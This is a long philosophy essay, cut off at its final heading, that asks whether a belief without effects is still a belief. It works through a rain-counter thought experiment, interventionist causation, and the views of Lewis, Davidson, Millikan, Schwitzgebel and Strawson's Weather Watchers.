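# Can a belief that causes nothing still be a belief?

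## What it means for a belief to have no effects

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is a state of taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives examples such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. An adult holds a vast number of beliefs and isn't thinking about most of them at any given moment. Beliefs also come in degrees. A farmer may be fairly sure that rain is coming without being certain, and a probability is a natural way to describe how sure she is. In the wide sense, then, to believe something is to take it to be the case or to give it some probability.

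People use beliefs to explain and predict what others do. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at this evening's party, anyone who knows this can predict that he will stay away. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, which gives this example, says that most philosophers of mind and action at the start of this century thought that beliefs and desires cause behaviour. A minority thinks that they are reasons for behaviour and that reasons are not causes. On both views, a belief normally has something to do with how the believer acts.

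In 1874 Thomas Huxley compared mental events to a steam whistle that contributes nothing to the work of the locomotive. He was defending epiphenomenalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) defines as the view that events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events have no physical effects. A belief can lack effects in at least four ways, and Huxley's whistle illustrates only one of them.

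### Content, causal role, disposition, intervention

The content of a belief is what the believer takes to be true. Galileo believed that the earth moves, and so do most people now. He would have said it in Italian, but the content is the same. It is true if the earth moves and false if it does not.

A thing's causal role is the pattern of causes and effects it typically has. Beliefs seem to have such a role. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red, and someone who wants a thing and believes that a certain action would get it will typically form the intention to act. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, regardless of what it is made of. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mousetrap can likewise be a spring, a box or a sheet of glue, as long as it can catch mice.

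A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. Salt in a dry cupboard is soluble, and a glass is disposed to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a harder case, a fragile glass in packing material that would stop it from breaking. Philosophers disagree about whether that glass is still disposed to break when struck or only disposed to break when struck without the packing. Similarly, an American who never travels may believe that there is at least one church in Nice and never act on that belief, though he would still say yes if someone asked. A dormant belief like his is not puzzling, unlike a belief for which some route to an effect is missing altogether.

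To find out whether a route exists, one needs the idea of an intervention. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, because low atmospheric pressure produces both the reading and the storm. Someone who watches the needle learns about the weather. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger does not bring on a storm. An intervention is a push of this kind: it sets one variable from outside, with the other causes held fixed, so as to see what changes. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, writes it with a "do" operator. In the barometer's case,

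$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low}) \neq P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle low})) = P(\text{storm}).$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention on a variable must cut it off from its usual causes and must not affect the supposed effect by some other path. Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because being treated encourages them. Her action fails the second condition because it led to their recovery without going through the drug. With interventions restricted in this way, Woodward (2007) says that X causes Y if there are possible interventions on X under which X and Y would vary together.

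### A rain counter and four attachments

Suppose a box on a roof has a rain sensor and one register that stores a whole number. The register starts at 0. The box adds 1 after a wet day and subtracts 1 after a dry day. The count is 3 after four wet days and one dry day, and also after ten wet days and seven dry ones, because the box stores only the difference.

Except for the weather, this machine comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which uses it as one example of a system whose states an observer can consistently read as beliefs about the source of its inputs. If the count is $k$ and the input $s$ is +1 or −1, the next count is $k + s$. One can doubt that such a simple machine believes anything, and a reader who finds the idea silly can treat the counter as a stand-in for something richer. The example is useful because all its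 causal arrows are easy to see.

The bare box has two causal links, one from today's weather to today's count and one from yesterday's count to today's. So the count always has at least one effect, on its own later values. If someone sets it to 40 tonight, it will be 41 or 39 tomorrow, and the change will affect every count after that.

Suppose the box is now sealed, with no display or motor, and has a second register that holds a 1 when the count is above zero and a 0 otherwise. The weather affects the count, and the count affects the second register, which affects nothing else. An intervention that moves the count from −2 to 5 flips the second register from 0 to 1 but changes nothing on the roof. If the count is a belief, it is an outwardly inert belief, one that affects other states inside the system but nothing in the system's environment. People come close to this condition. The Stanford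 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it. His belief still produces disapproval and silent sentences in his head. Unlike the sealed counter, which has no means of output, he could speak if the political climate changed.

In the next case, the count works as before but also sets a further register, the copy, which takes on the same number every evening. The weather influences the count and the count influences the copy, but no other part of the box responds to the copy. The copy does not even influence its own later state, because each evening's number overwrites the last. If someone set it to 40 by hand, the 40 would be gone by the next evening without having altered anything. Like Huxley's whistle, the copy is a wholly inert variable: other states set it, and it influences none of the system's later states or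 outputs. Yet it tracks the weather exactly as well as the count does. Someone who only watched the box would see the copy, the count and tomorrow's count all moving together, like the needle and the storm, and could not tell which of the two registers influenced tomorrow's count. Intervening on each register would show this within a day.

In a footnote in *Notes to Epiphenomenalism*, Robinson (2019) draws a distinction similar to the one between these two cases. He separates the claim that mental events have no effects at all from the claim that they may affect other mental events but never anything physical. He then sets the distinction aside because keeping it would make his arguments tediously repetitive. That is reasonable for his purpose, since the mental has no influence on the physical in either version. Here, however, both registers are physical, and the distinction is between the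 inside of a system and its surroundings. A functionalist, who defines a belief partly by its effects on other states, has much stronger grounds for calling the sealed count a belief than for calling the copy one.

The third way of having no effects needs no new hardware. The count stands at 3, and an observer says that the counter is "89% sure the climate is wet". That figure is correct if a wet climate brings rain on two days in three, a dry climate brings it on one day in three, and the two were equally likely at the start. But no part of the box stores the figure. The causal diagram has the same arrows as the bare box's, and none of them connects to the 89%. The observer gets from 3 to 89% by a rule of translation, which Virgo and colleagues call an interpretation map, a function that assigns a belief to each internal state. They distinguish this map from the arrows in a causal diagram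 because it pairs states with beliefs and does not model what influences what.

No intervention on the box can change the 89% while the count stays at 3. The observer can change it without touching the box, by changing her assumptions. If she supposes instead that rain falls on three days in four in a wet climate and one in four in a dry one, the same count gives about 96%. So the 89% is an attributed belief, one that an interpreter assigns to a system to describe or explain it. The best-known practice of this kind is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The observer's remark may have effects, such as a neighbour hearing it and buying a raincoat. But those effects come about through the observer and the neighbour, and the counter would have gone on in the same way if she had said nothing.

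The last attachment is an umbrella, which a motor connected to the register opens over the roof when the count is 3 or more. The weather changes the count, the count starts the motor, and the motor opens the umbrella, so the count plainly has an effect on the world. The doubt is whether its content matters to that effect, since often only some of a cause's properties matter to what it brings about. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, someone slips on a banana peel because it is slippery. Its yellowness doesn't matter, because a slippery peel of another colour would have had the same result. Someone else gets a soda from a machine using a convincing counterfeit dollar, because the machine responds to the bill's size, design and texture, and where it was printed makes no difference.

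The fact that the count is about the weather may be causally irrelevant, like the bill's place of printing. If someone replaced the rain sensor with a turnstile that sends +1 when a person enters the building and −1 when a person leaves, a count of 3 would be about people, but the umbrella would still open. One of the encyclopedia's conditions for a property to be causally relevant is that the effect would not have happened without it, and being about rain fails that condition here. If this is right, the count causes the umbrella to open, but its content plays no part in causing it.

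We ordinarily think that the content of people's beliefs affects what they do. In an example from PhilPapers' *Externalism and Mental Causation*, a man's belief that the water in a bucket is frozen helps cause him to put the bucket over a fire, and it does so because of its content. If he had believed the water was steaming hot, he would have left it alone. This is persuasive, but it is a weaker test than the turnstile, which changes the content and leaves the inner state as it was. A man who believes the water is steaming presumably also has a different brain state, so the bucket example changes both. Defenders of content can still reply that whoever built the box connected the register to an umbrella because the register tracked rain, so the content helps to explain why the wiring is there, even if it doesn't explain why the motor turned this morning. Because of this reply, we can say only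 that content *may* be idle.

### Effects on what?

Strictly speaking, almost everything physical has effects. The copy register draws current and warms the box a little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same problem with comparing an inert mind to a shadow, since a shadow darkens the ground it falls on. So "no effect" has to mean no effect on the variables in the description. Scientists who work with causal models already use this approach. In Pearl's equations, each variable depends on the direct causes the modeller has listed and on an error term, which combines the influence of everything left out. For the rain counter, the list includes the weather, the registers, the motor and the umbrella, but not the temperature of the box.

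If we added the box's temperature to the list of variables, we would have to ask whether it depends on the number in the copy. One definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the causal effect of X on Y as the difference between the value Y takes when an intervention sets X to one value and the value Y takes when X is set to another. If the copy gives off the same warmth when it holds 3 as when it holds 40, the register warms the box but the number has no effect on the temperature. If the warmth differs, the number affects the temperature, and the copy is no longer wholly inert relative to the longer list.

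This doesn't make the four cases arbitrary, but it does mean that the list of variables and the boundary of the system have to stay fixed during an argument. With a loose enough list, one could count a slightly warmer wire as an effect and claim that no state is inert. It is more tempting to leave too much out. A description of a person that omitted her voice and limbs would make all her beliefs outwardly inert, but only because of what the description omitted.

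### Why an argument about one case often fails for another

The cases do not exclude one another, so the same object can be an example of each. A single box could have the second register, the copy and the umbrella, as well as an observer on the roof announcing percentages. This is one reason discussions of "beliefs that do nothing" go wrong so easily.

The paralysed person is a standard difficulty for the view that believing is a readiness to behave in certain ways. She surely still has beliefs, so a belief need not be able to move a body at the moment. Her case does not show that the copy register might also be a belief, because her beliefs still affect her other thoughts and would guide her movements again if she recovered. The register does not affect other thoughts, and it is doubtful that it counts as able to guide movement in the way her beliefs are, since it would need new wiring,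 while she needs only the removal of an obstacle.

The opposite argument, that we have no reason to regard the copy as a belief because the box would carry on exactly as before without it, is no stronger. That may be true of the copy, but the argument does not apply to beliefs whose only effects are internal, because deleting the count in the sealed box would stop the second register from responding to the weather. It does not apply to the observer's 89% either, because there is nothing to delete. An objection to attributed beliefs has to be an objection to the practice of attribution itself, for instance that it is too easy or that it explains nothing.

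Idle content differs from the other cases because the state does have effects. The worry is that the state's content plays no part in causing them, so pointing at the open umbrella does not answer it. If the worry is sound, it is hard to see why it would apply only to counters and not also to the man with the bucket, whose belief nobody would have thought lacked effects.

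## Why many philosophers say a belief must be able to cause behaviour

The copy register in the rain counter holds an accurate number, but that number affects nothing. Many people would refuse to call it a belief, because they think of beliefs as things one acts on. In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". The copy doesn't fit this description, because even if it is a map, nothing uses it to steer.

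Ramsey (1931) also used the link with action to measure belief. In *Truth and probability*, he treated degrees of belief as causal dispositions, which show in what a person is willing to do and which bets she will take. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, and the most a farmer will give for it is 70p. Her degree of belief in rain is then about 0.7. Money is a crude unit, since a pound matters more to some people than to others, so Ramsey started from propositions he called ethically neutral, whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake. Say the farmer would rather have a holiday than a day's work. If she doesn't mind whether she gets the holiday when such a proposition is true and the work when it is false, or the other way round, she believes the proposition to degree one half. Ramsey could use propositions believed to that degree to build a scale of how much she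 values different outcomes, and then use the scale to find her other degrees of belief.

This doesn't prove that a creature with no way of betting has no degrees of belief, just as people had fevers before anyone owned a thermometer. Ramsey's method gives us a causal requirement only if we also assume, as Ramsey did, that a degree of belief is the same thing as the disposition.

### Lewis on the meaning of "belief"

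The American philosopher David Lewis had an argument for a claim of that kind. In 1972 he proposed a form of functionalism in which common-sense psychology supplies the causal role that defines each mental state. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, break his reasoning about belief into steps, which come to this:

1. Theoretical terms take their meaning from causal roles in a theory. To be a gluon is to play the role that particle physics assigns to gluons.
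2. We all have implicit knowledge of a theory about how beliefs and desires lead people to act, and we use it to predict and explain behaviour. Philosophers call it folk psychology.
3. "Belief" is a theoretical term of folk psychology.
4. So it is true by definition that anyone's beliefs, if they have any, play the causal role that folk psychology specifies.

The conclusion rules out the copy register as a belief, but leaves open whether there are any beliefs, just as the definition of "gluon" leaves open whether there are gluons. The sealed count is harder to classify. In folk psychology, perception causes beliefs, beliefs interact with other mental states, and beliefs and desires together cause behaviour. The sealed count has something like the first two parts of this role but lacks the third, and the four steps do not settle how much of the role a state must play to be a belief.

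Smithies and colleagues think the argument wrongly assumes that "belief" gets its whole meaning from a theory for predicting behaviour. In their view, we also know belief by introspection, as a feeling of conviction. They add that we can conceive of whole communities whose beliefs are not even minimally rational, although Lewis included minimal rationality in his description of belief's role. A follower of Lewis can reply that the people we imagine in such a community are only in some state that resembles belief. The appeal to feeling is also open to the objection that most of what anyone believes at a given moment comes with no feeling. Smithies and colleagues could appeal instead to a readiness to feel conviction, but then they too would be defining belief partly by a disposition.

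### Davidson on the reason someone acted on

Donald Davidson's argument in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) is about explaining actions, so it does not depend on a theory of what words mean. *Beliefs as inner causes* (Curry 2018) reconstructs it with the example of Patrick, a graduate student who walks to the fridge for a bottle of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink. Patrick believes that Soylent is filling, nutritious and delicious. Any of these beliefs would give him a reason to go, but he goes because he is hungry and believes the drink is filling. What makes that the reason he acted on, when he had the others too?

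Davidson argued that each action has a primary reason, or set of reasons, that uniquely explains it, and that a reason can do this only if it is, or points to, the inner cause that produced the action. So Patrick's belief that the drink was filling explains his trip because it caused the trip and his belief about the taste did not. Davidson held that, strictly, only events cause things, and a belief is a standing state. Citing Patrick's belief is therefore an indirect way of citing some event, such as his remembering that the drink was there.

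Even if both premises are true, the conclusion covers only beliefs that explain actions, and most people have many beliefs they never act on. To show that every belief must be able to cause behaviour, the argument needs the further premise that a state is a belief only if it could be someone's reason for acting. That premise is plausible for human beings, but Galen Strawson puts it in doubt with his Weather Watchers, imagined creatures who think but have no disposition to act.

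### Four strengths of the requirement

The requirement that a belief be able to cause behaviour can be read more or less strictly. The strictest reading is that a belief must actually affect behaviour at some point. This is too strict, since the American who never travels would then not count as having a belief about the church in Nice. On a weaker reading, a belief need only be disposed to affect behaviour, so both he and the silent Muscovite count as believers.

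Lewis thought that not every individual with a belief needs even a disposition to act on it. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, he imagined a madman whose pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and who has no inclination to make it stop. Lewis counted him as being in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in human beings generally. Lewis (1983) extended the point to beliefs in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. In the original essay, he had asked how to work out what one man, Karl, believes and desires from the physical facts about Karl alone. He now called this unduly individualistic, unless Karl is the only one of his kind. On this view, a man could hum whenever he believes that it is raining, yet have no tendency to take an umbrella or say that it is wet. He would have the belief if his inner state were the one that makes most people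 fetch an umbrella.

Lewis's account depends on which population counts. He wanted it to be our own, to include the individual, to be one in which the individual is not exceptional, and to be a natural kind such as a species. The madman is exceptional but meets the other conditions. Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) points out an odd consequence. Suppose a man's state plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. On Lewis's account, he is in pain. If someone killed the majority, he would be hungry instead, although nothing inside him had changed. This is less strange for belief than for pain, because what a person means by a word depends partly on how others use it, and belief may be similar.

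A worse problem concerns indeterminacy. The draft paper *Of Mice and Madmen* points out that Lewis defines an individual's state mainly by what is statistically normal in the population, and that one could swap the states of particular individuals without changing what is normal. The paper concludes that Lewis's definition would let us interpret anyone as having any internally consistent set of beliefs and desires. It does not argue that we should therefore give up Lewis's kind of functionalism, but his definition clearly needs some further restriction.

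The last reading comes from Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher who explains representation by biological function. A thing's function, in her sense, is what its ancestors did that explains why they were reproduced. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though hardly any do. Similarly, a state could have the function of guiding action even if it seldom guides any. Millikan's reading is less demanding than Lewis's in that respect, but it also requires a history. A physical duplicate of an ordinary adult that formed by chance this morning would have all the usual dispositions but no functions, because it would have no ancestors.

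| A belief must have | Outwardly inert belief | Wholly inert variable | Attributed belief | Idle content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effects on behaviour | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes | Allows |
| A disposition to affect behaviour | Excludes, unless an obstacle merely blocks the output | Excludes | Excludes | Allows |
| Typical effects in its kind | Allows, if such states guide action in others of the kind | Allows, on the same condition | Excludes | Allows |
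| The function of guiding action | Allows, if the state has that function | Allows, on the same condition | Excludes | Allows |

The second column shows, surprisingly, that a wholly inert register could be a belief. On Lewis's reading it could be one if the corresponding register drives a motor in most boxes of the same model. On Millikan's it could be one if it descends from registers that drove a motor or, for a machine, if someone designed it to drive one. In both cases the register is a defective member of a kind that works. If the register never drives anything in any box of that model, neither account gives a reason to count it as a belief.

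The observer's "89% sure" does badly on every reading of the requirement because it is not a separate state of the box. Someone who wants to keep attributed beliefs has to say that the requirement applies to the system, whose dispositions make the attribution correct, and not to the percentage. The umbrella counter passes on every reading because its count opens the umbrella, even though the count's content may have no effect. To exclude the counter, one would have to require that a belief cause behaviour *because of* its content. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument casts doubt on whether beliefs can do this, and Fred Dretske tried to explain how they can.

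### Do ordinary people treat beliefs as inner causes?

Curry thinks Davidson convinced philosophers and psychologists that ordinary people treat beliefs as parts of a mental mechanism that produce behaviour, and that nobody has good evidence that they do. The objection relies on Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of cause. When a stone hits a window and breaks it, the stone produces the break. The break also depends on the window's brittleness, because the glass would not have broken without it, even though the brittleness doesn't hit anything. Gilbert Ryle had already compared explanations by belief to "it broke because it was brittle" in 1949. On Ryle's view, to say that Patrick believes Soylent is delicious is to say what sort of person he is. He talks about it fondly, thinks of it when hungry and enjoys drinking it, and fetching a bottle fits that pattern.

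Curry then finds nothing in the psychological evidence that favours cogs over patterns. Children who pass false-belief tests also tend to be better at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, but that kind of reasoning is at least as close to dependence as to production. Preschoolers explain nearly all intended actions by beliefs and desires, but this doesn't show what they take beliefs to be. The most direct evidence comes from Tania Lombrozo's 2010 experiments. People judged causes by both production and dependence when they explained accidents by their mechanisms, but tended to use dependence alone when they explained intentional actions by their purposes. If an outcome depended on two people who had acted intentionally, participants gave both similar causal ratings, even though only one was physically connected to the outcome.

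Davidson's question about Patrick still needs an answer. Curry doubts that every action has one primary reason, because "why did he go to the fridge?" and "why did he fetch Soylent?" may call for different beliefs. But even if every action does have one, Curry answers that we have described Patrick's action in too little detail. Patrick walked to the fridge hungrily and not gluttonously, and these are different actions even if they would look the same on film. The belief that Soylent is filling fits the hungry walk. This seems only to move the difficulty. Patrick has both dispositions, so something has to make this walk a hungry one, and the obvious candidate is what caused it. Curry concedes that Davidson's conclusion may be true even though the argument for it fails.

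The objection also leaves most of the causal requirement intact. Curry accepts that behaviour would have been different without the belief, and this dependence is causation by Woodward's intervention test. Lewis also analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, so his argument doesn't require beliefs to be parts of an inner mechanism. The copy register fails the causal requirement whether causation is understood as a mechanism or as this kind of dependence.

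Representationalists also require an inner mechanism. They hold that to have a belief is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, typically one that the mind stores. Before Curry's paper came out, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had given them a reply in *Against dispositionalism* (2017), which says that the way people ascribe beliefs may be superficial, but it does not follow that belief itself is. They argue from psychology. Inference is a causal process, in which believing P and believing that if P then Q cause someone to believe Q. A disposition does nothing until an event triggers it, and they think that for behaviour this event is the activation of a representation.

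One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples is an old card-sorting task. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of "non-diamonds and non-hearts", though the cards are the same. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to the negations in the second group's representation of the task, which take extra processing. A dispositionalist can report that the second group is disposed to sort more slowly, but would still have to explain why.

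This is a good reason to think that human beliefs involve representations whose structure affects behaviour, but it does not show that every possible believer has such representations. It also changes the grounds for the requirement, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use cognitive science to determine the causal role of belief, whereas Lewis relied on common sense.

### An experiment on which beliefs people mention

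According to Curry, nobody had designed an experiment on whether adults think of beliefs as inner causes. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) asked a related question: which beliefs do observers pick out from the many that a person probably has? They showed 41 people in the United States animations of a player trying to reach a treasure chest. Locked doors blocked the way, each door needed a key of the same colour, and some keys were in closed boxes. Six maps with three versions each made 18 scenarios, though the paper also gives the number as 21. After each animation, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to give each as a description. The instructions did not mention explanation or causes.

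The researchers then tried to predict the rankings from a model of a player who acts more or less rationally on what she believes. The model gave each statement three scores:

- *Accuracy* is the probability that the statement is true of the player, given everything she has done so far.
- *Informativity* is how much the statement would change the beliefs of a listener who can see the map but has drawn no conclusions from the player's moves.
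- *Causal relevance* is how much the player's latest moves depend on the belief.

For causal relevance, the model intervenes on the belief at the moment when the player's beliefs last changed, usually the last time she opened a box. Let $\mathrm{Nec}$ be the probability that she would not have made the observed moves if the model set the statement to false, and $\mathrm{Suf}$ the probability that she would have made them if the model set it to true. Let $N$ be how probable the statement was beforehand. Then

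$$\text{Causal relevance} = \big[(1-N)\,\mathrm{Nec}\big]^{a}\,\big[N\,\mathrm{Suf}\big]^{b},$$

where the researchers chose the weights $a$ and $b$ to fit the data. If a player walks to box 1, her belief that it holds a blue key scores well, because she would probably have gone elsewhere without it. Her belief that box 2 is empty, once she has looked inside, has $N = 1$. That makes the first bracket zero, so the whole score is zero however true the statement is.

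Accuracy alone correlated with the average human rankings at 0.36, informativity alone at 0.43, and the two together at 0.68. Causal relevance alone correlated at 0.81, and adding the other two scores raised this only to 0.82. For comparison, the rankings of one half of the participants correlated with those of the other half at 0.94.

These results suggest that people prefer to mention beliefs on which the action depended, but the evidence is less clear than the gap between 0.68 and 0.81 makes it look. The predictions of the causal model and the accuracy-and-informativity model correlated with each other at 0.81, and Ying and colleagues say that many of their scenarios do not separate the two models well. They also fitted the weights to the same rankings they then used to test the model.

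The result is neutral in Curry's dispute, because the causal score measures dependence, which Ryle's followers accept. It is even less informative about whether a belief with no effects is possible. A participant who ranks "the player believes that box 2 is empty" last is judging it a poor thing to say about someone walking towards box 1, without denying that the player believes it.

### Which of a billion beliefs did the causing?

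In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) raises a difficulty for the view that particular beliefs cause particular actions. Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the usual place, and so on. If her beliefs about the beer can vary in nine respects, such as brand, number and location, with ten possibilities for each, she has a billion of them. If beliefs are stored representations and specific ones cause each action, there must be a fact about exactly which of the billion got Cynthia off the couch, whether it was one, 37 or 814,406 of them.

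Schwitzgebel calls this the problem of causal specification and thinks it is a pseudo-problem that the theory creates. Nobody expects the First World War to have had a single cause that could be stated in one precisely correct sentence. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he uses the same fridge to illustrate his own view. On his view, to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as someone with that belief characteristically would. Cynthia is disposed to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and to feel surprised if she finds none. We can describe that pattern in more or less detail, as we can the outline of a hill, without having to pick one description as correct.

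Representationalists usually answer that Cynthia stores only a few of these beliefs, perhaps that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door, and can quickly derive the rest. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that which ones she stores is an empirical question. Other things being equal, using a stored representation should be faster than making an inference, so someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127. They admit that speed alone doesn't show whether a belief is stored, since a person may take longer to recall an old password than to work out something new and easy.

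Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, doubts that such tests could work, because the time it takes to process the words would obscure the difference. He also thinks that "quickly derivable" counts too many propositions as beliefs. Anyone who knows the rule about adding up digits can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, but few people believed it before they did the sum. This second objection is stronger, because a better experiment might solve the problem of measuring response times, but representationalists would still need to explain which derivable propositions a person believes.

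If causing is a matter of dependence, though, much of the problem goes away. If Cynthia did not believe there was any beer in the fridge, she would stay on the couch. If only her belief about the brand were different, she would still get up. So whether she gets up depends on her belief that there is beer, not on her belief that it is Lucky Lager, and we can say this without looking inside her head. Several neighbouring beliefs may pass the same test, but that is no more troubling than a road closing both because the flood is over half a metre deep and because it is over forty centimetres deep. The problem remains serious for those who say that one stored sentence, and not its neighbours, produced the action.

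Schwitzgebel still faces the causal requirement. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum note that he has admitted to being unsure what to say about how dispositions cause things. They argue that he cannot just deny that beliefs are causes, since he accepts that beliefs serve as premises in inferences. A dispositionalist who grants that Cynthia would have stayed on the couch without her belief has accepted a causal requirement in the dependence sense. To avoid this, the dispositionalist would have to say that getting up is a manifestation of the belief and not a separate effect, since dependence counts as causation only between distinct things.

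## Believers that cannot act on the world

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson imagined believers he called the Weather Watchers. These intelligent creatures live rooted to the surface of their planet and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions and thoughts, and they understand that the world around them exists in space and does not depend on them. But unlike Cynthia and Lewis's madman, they have no way of behaving. Their bodies lack the parts for it, and nothing in their mental lives has an effect that anyone else could observe. Strawson adds that they are not even disposed to behave.

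Suppose a Weather Watcher sees dark clouds building in the west and comes to believe it will rain by evening. It wants a dry evening, so it is uneasy all afternoon. When the wind turns and the clouds break up, the Weather Watcher is surprised and pleased. A person in the same state of mind might have brought in the washing. The Weather Watcher's belief is outwardly inert, like the count in the sealed box, because it affects what the Weather Watcher expects and feels but changes nothing in its surroundings.

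Strawson's argument is about concepts, so it doesn't matter that nobody expects to meet such a creature. It comes to this:

1. The description of the Weather Watchers is coherent.
2. Creatures that fit the description have beliefs and desires.
3. They have no disposition to behave in any way.
4. So neither believing nor desiring is, even in part, a matter of being disposed to behave.

Strawson argues against an assumption he calls neobehaviourism. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) describes it as the habit of treating desires as inseparable from dispositions to overt, public behaviour, as opposed to something like doing sums in one's head. Strawson ties desire to feeling instead of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), he does so for two reasons. First, he thinks that only a conscious being can have states that are about something, and that pleasure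 and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. Second, he thinks that creatures with no disposition to act would still seem to want whatever would please them.

The Weather Watchers are a harder case for the causal requirement than the madman was. Lewis could say that the madman's state is the one that typically produces the right behaviour in human beings, but no Weather Watcher behaves at all. On Millikan's version, whether they have beliefs depends on their ancestry. If they descend from animals that used beliefs to guide their movements, their states might still have the function of guiding action. But we can just as easily suppose that their ancestors were rooted too, in which case their states would not have inherited that function.

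### Super-spartans and perfect pretenders

Philosophers had used imaginary people against behaviourism before. In 1963 Hilary Putnam described a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain but, for ideological reasons, have learned by a great effort of will to show none of the usual signs of it. In a more extreme version, they never admit to being in pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* adds perfect pretenders, who feel no pain but act in every way as if they did. If both are possible, then a disposition to pain behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain.

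A behaviourist who wants to define mental states in purely physical terms can account for a paralysed woman who wants to move. He can say that she is disposed to move if able, and that a severed spinal cord or a dose of curare has made her unable. The super-spartan, however, keeps still because he wants to, so the behaviourist can make an exception for him only by mentioning another mental state, which the definition was meant to avoid. The same difficulty arises for belief, because someone who believes that it might rain is disposed to carry an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry.

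This is a good objection to defining mental states one at a time by the behaviour they produce. It is a much weaker reason for thinking that a mental state can have no connection with behaviour, because a super-spartan in pain would scream if he stopped caring about the ideology. *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends behaviourists on similar grounds. It argues that hardly any of them thought everyone in pain behaves in the same obvious way. Their usual claim was that people whose states of mind differ will also differ in their dispositions to behave, in some way that others could find out. Super-spartans are like the silent Muscovite of 1937, who would have spoken in a different political climate. No such change would get a Weather Watcher to speak, so Strawson's case is a better test of whether belief needs behaviour.

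### Does the body only block the disposition?

The obvious reply to Strawson is that the Weather Watchers do have dispositions to act, but their bodies block them, as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. The Weather Watcher that dreaded rain would have taken shelter if it had had legs.

Strawson answers, in Milligan's statement of his rule, that the trigger for a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Suppose a man is disposed to applaud at the end of Wagner's *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals in his body would applaud too if someone first organised them into a man like him, but nobody would say the heap is disposed to applaud. If the rule applies to the Weather Watcher, it has at most a disposition to acquire a disposition.

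Some of Strawson's commentators have considered this last distinction a quibble, but Milligan defends it with a moral example. If Gandhi had come to believe that murder was desirable and that the right occasion had arrived, he would have tried to commit it. It would be absurd to infer that Gandhi had a disposition to murder that differed only slightly from Jack the Ripper's. Milligan concludes that a trigger also cannot include a change in someone's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which actions would bring them about. The part about actions seems too strict. A woman who wants beer and thinks the shop is shut would set off as soon as she heard that it was open. Milligan's rule implies that she is not yet disposed to go, which is odd. Strawson needs only the narrower rule, so he can avoid this problem.

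Whether giving a Weather Watcher legs would turn it into an agent depends on how much it lacks. If it has everything a human being has except muscles, it is very much like a paralysed person. Milligan holds that a paralysed person is still an agent and still has her dispositions, and that she is frustrated partly because those dispositions lead to no action. In that case, step 3 is false. But if nothing in the Weather Watcher turns a belief and a desire into an attempt to do something, it would need new mental equipment as well as a new body, and step 3 is true. Strawson must mean this second version, since he says his creatures have no disposition to behave. It seems no less coherent than the first, because everything the creature thinks and feels about the clouds could be the same.

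Someone who wants to keep the causal requirement could loosen it so that it covers any state that would guide behaviour if the system had suitable equipment. But the copy register in the rain counter would open an umbrella if someone wired it to a motor. If the Weather Watcher's belief meets this looser requirement, so does the copy, and it is hard to think of a state that wouldn't.

The copy and the Weather Watcher do differ, though. Whoever wires up the copy has to decide what a count of 40 should make the motor do. Whoever gives the Weather Watcher a body and the capacity to act on its desires doesn't have to decide what each belief should make it do. Its belief that rain is coming is already connected with its dislike of getting wet and its knowledge of where the overhanging rocks are, so it would head for the rocks. But this is a difference in how the belief relates to other mental states,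 so anyone who relies on it is no longer requiring a belief to affect behaviour.

### Wanting and believing

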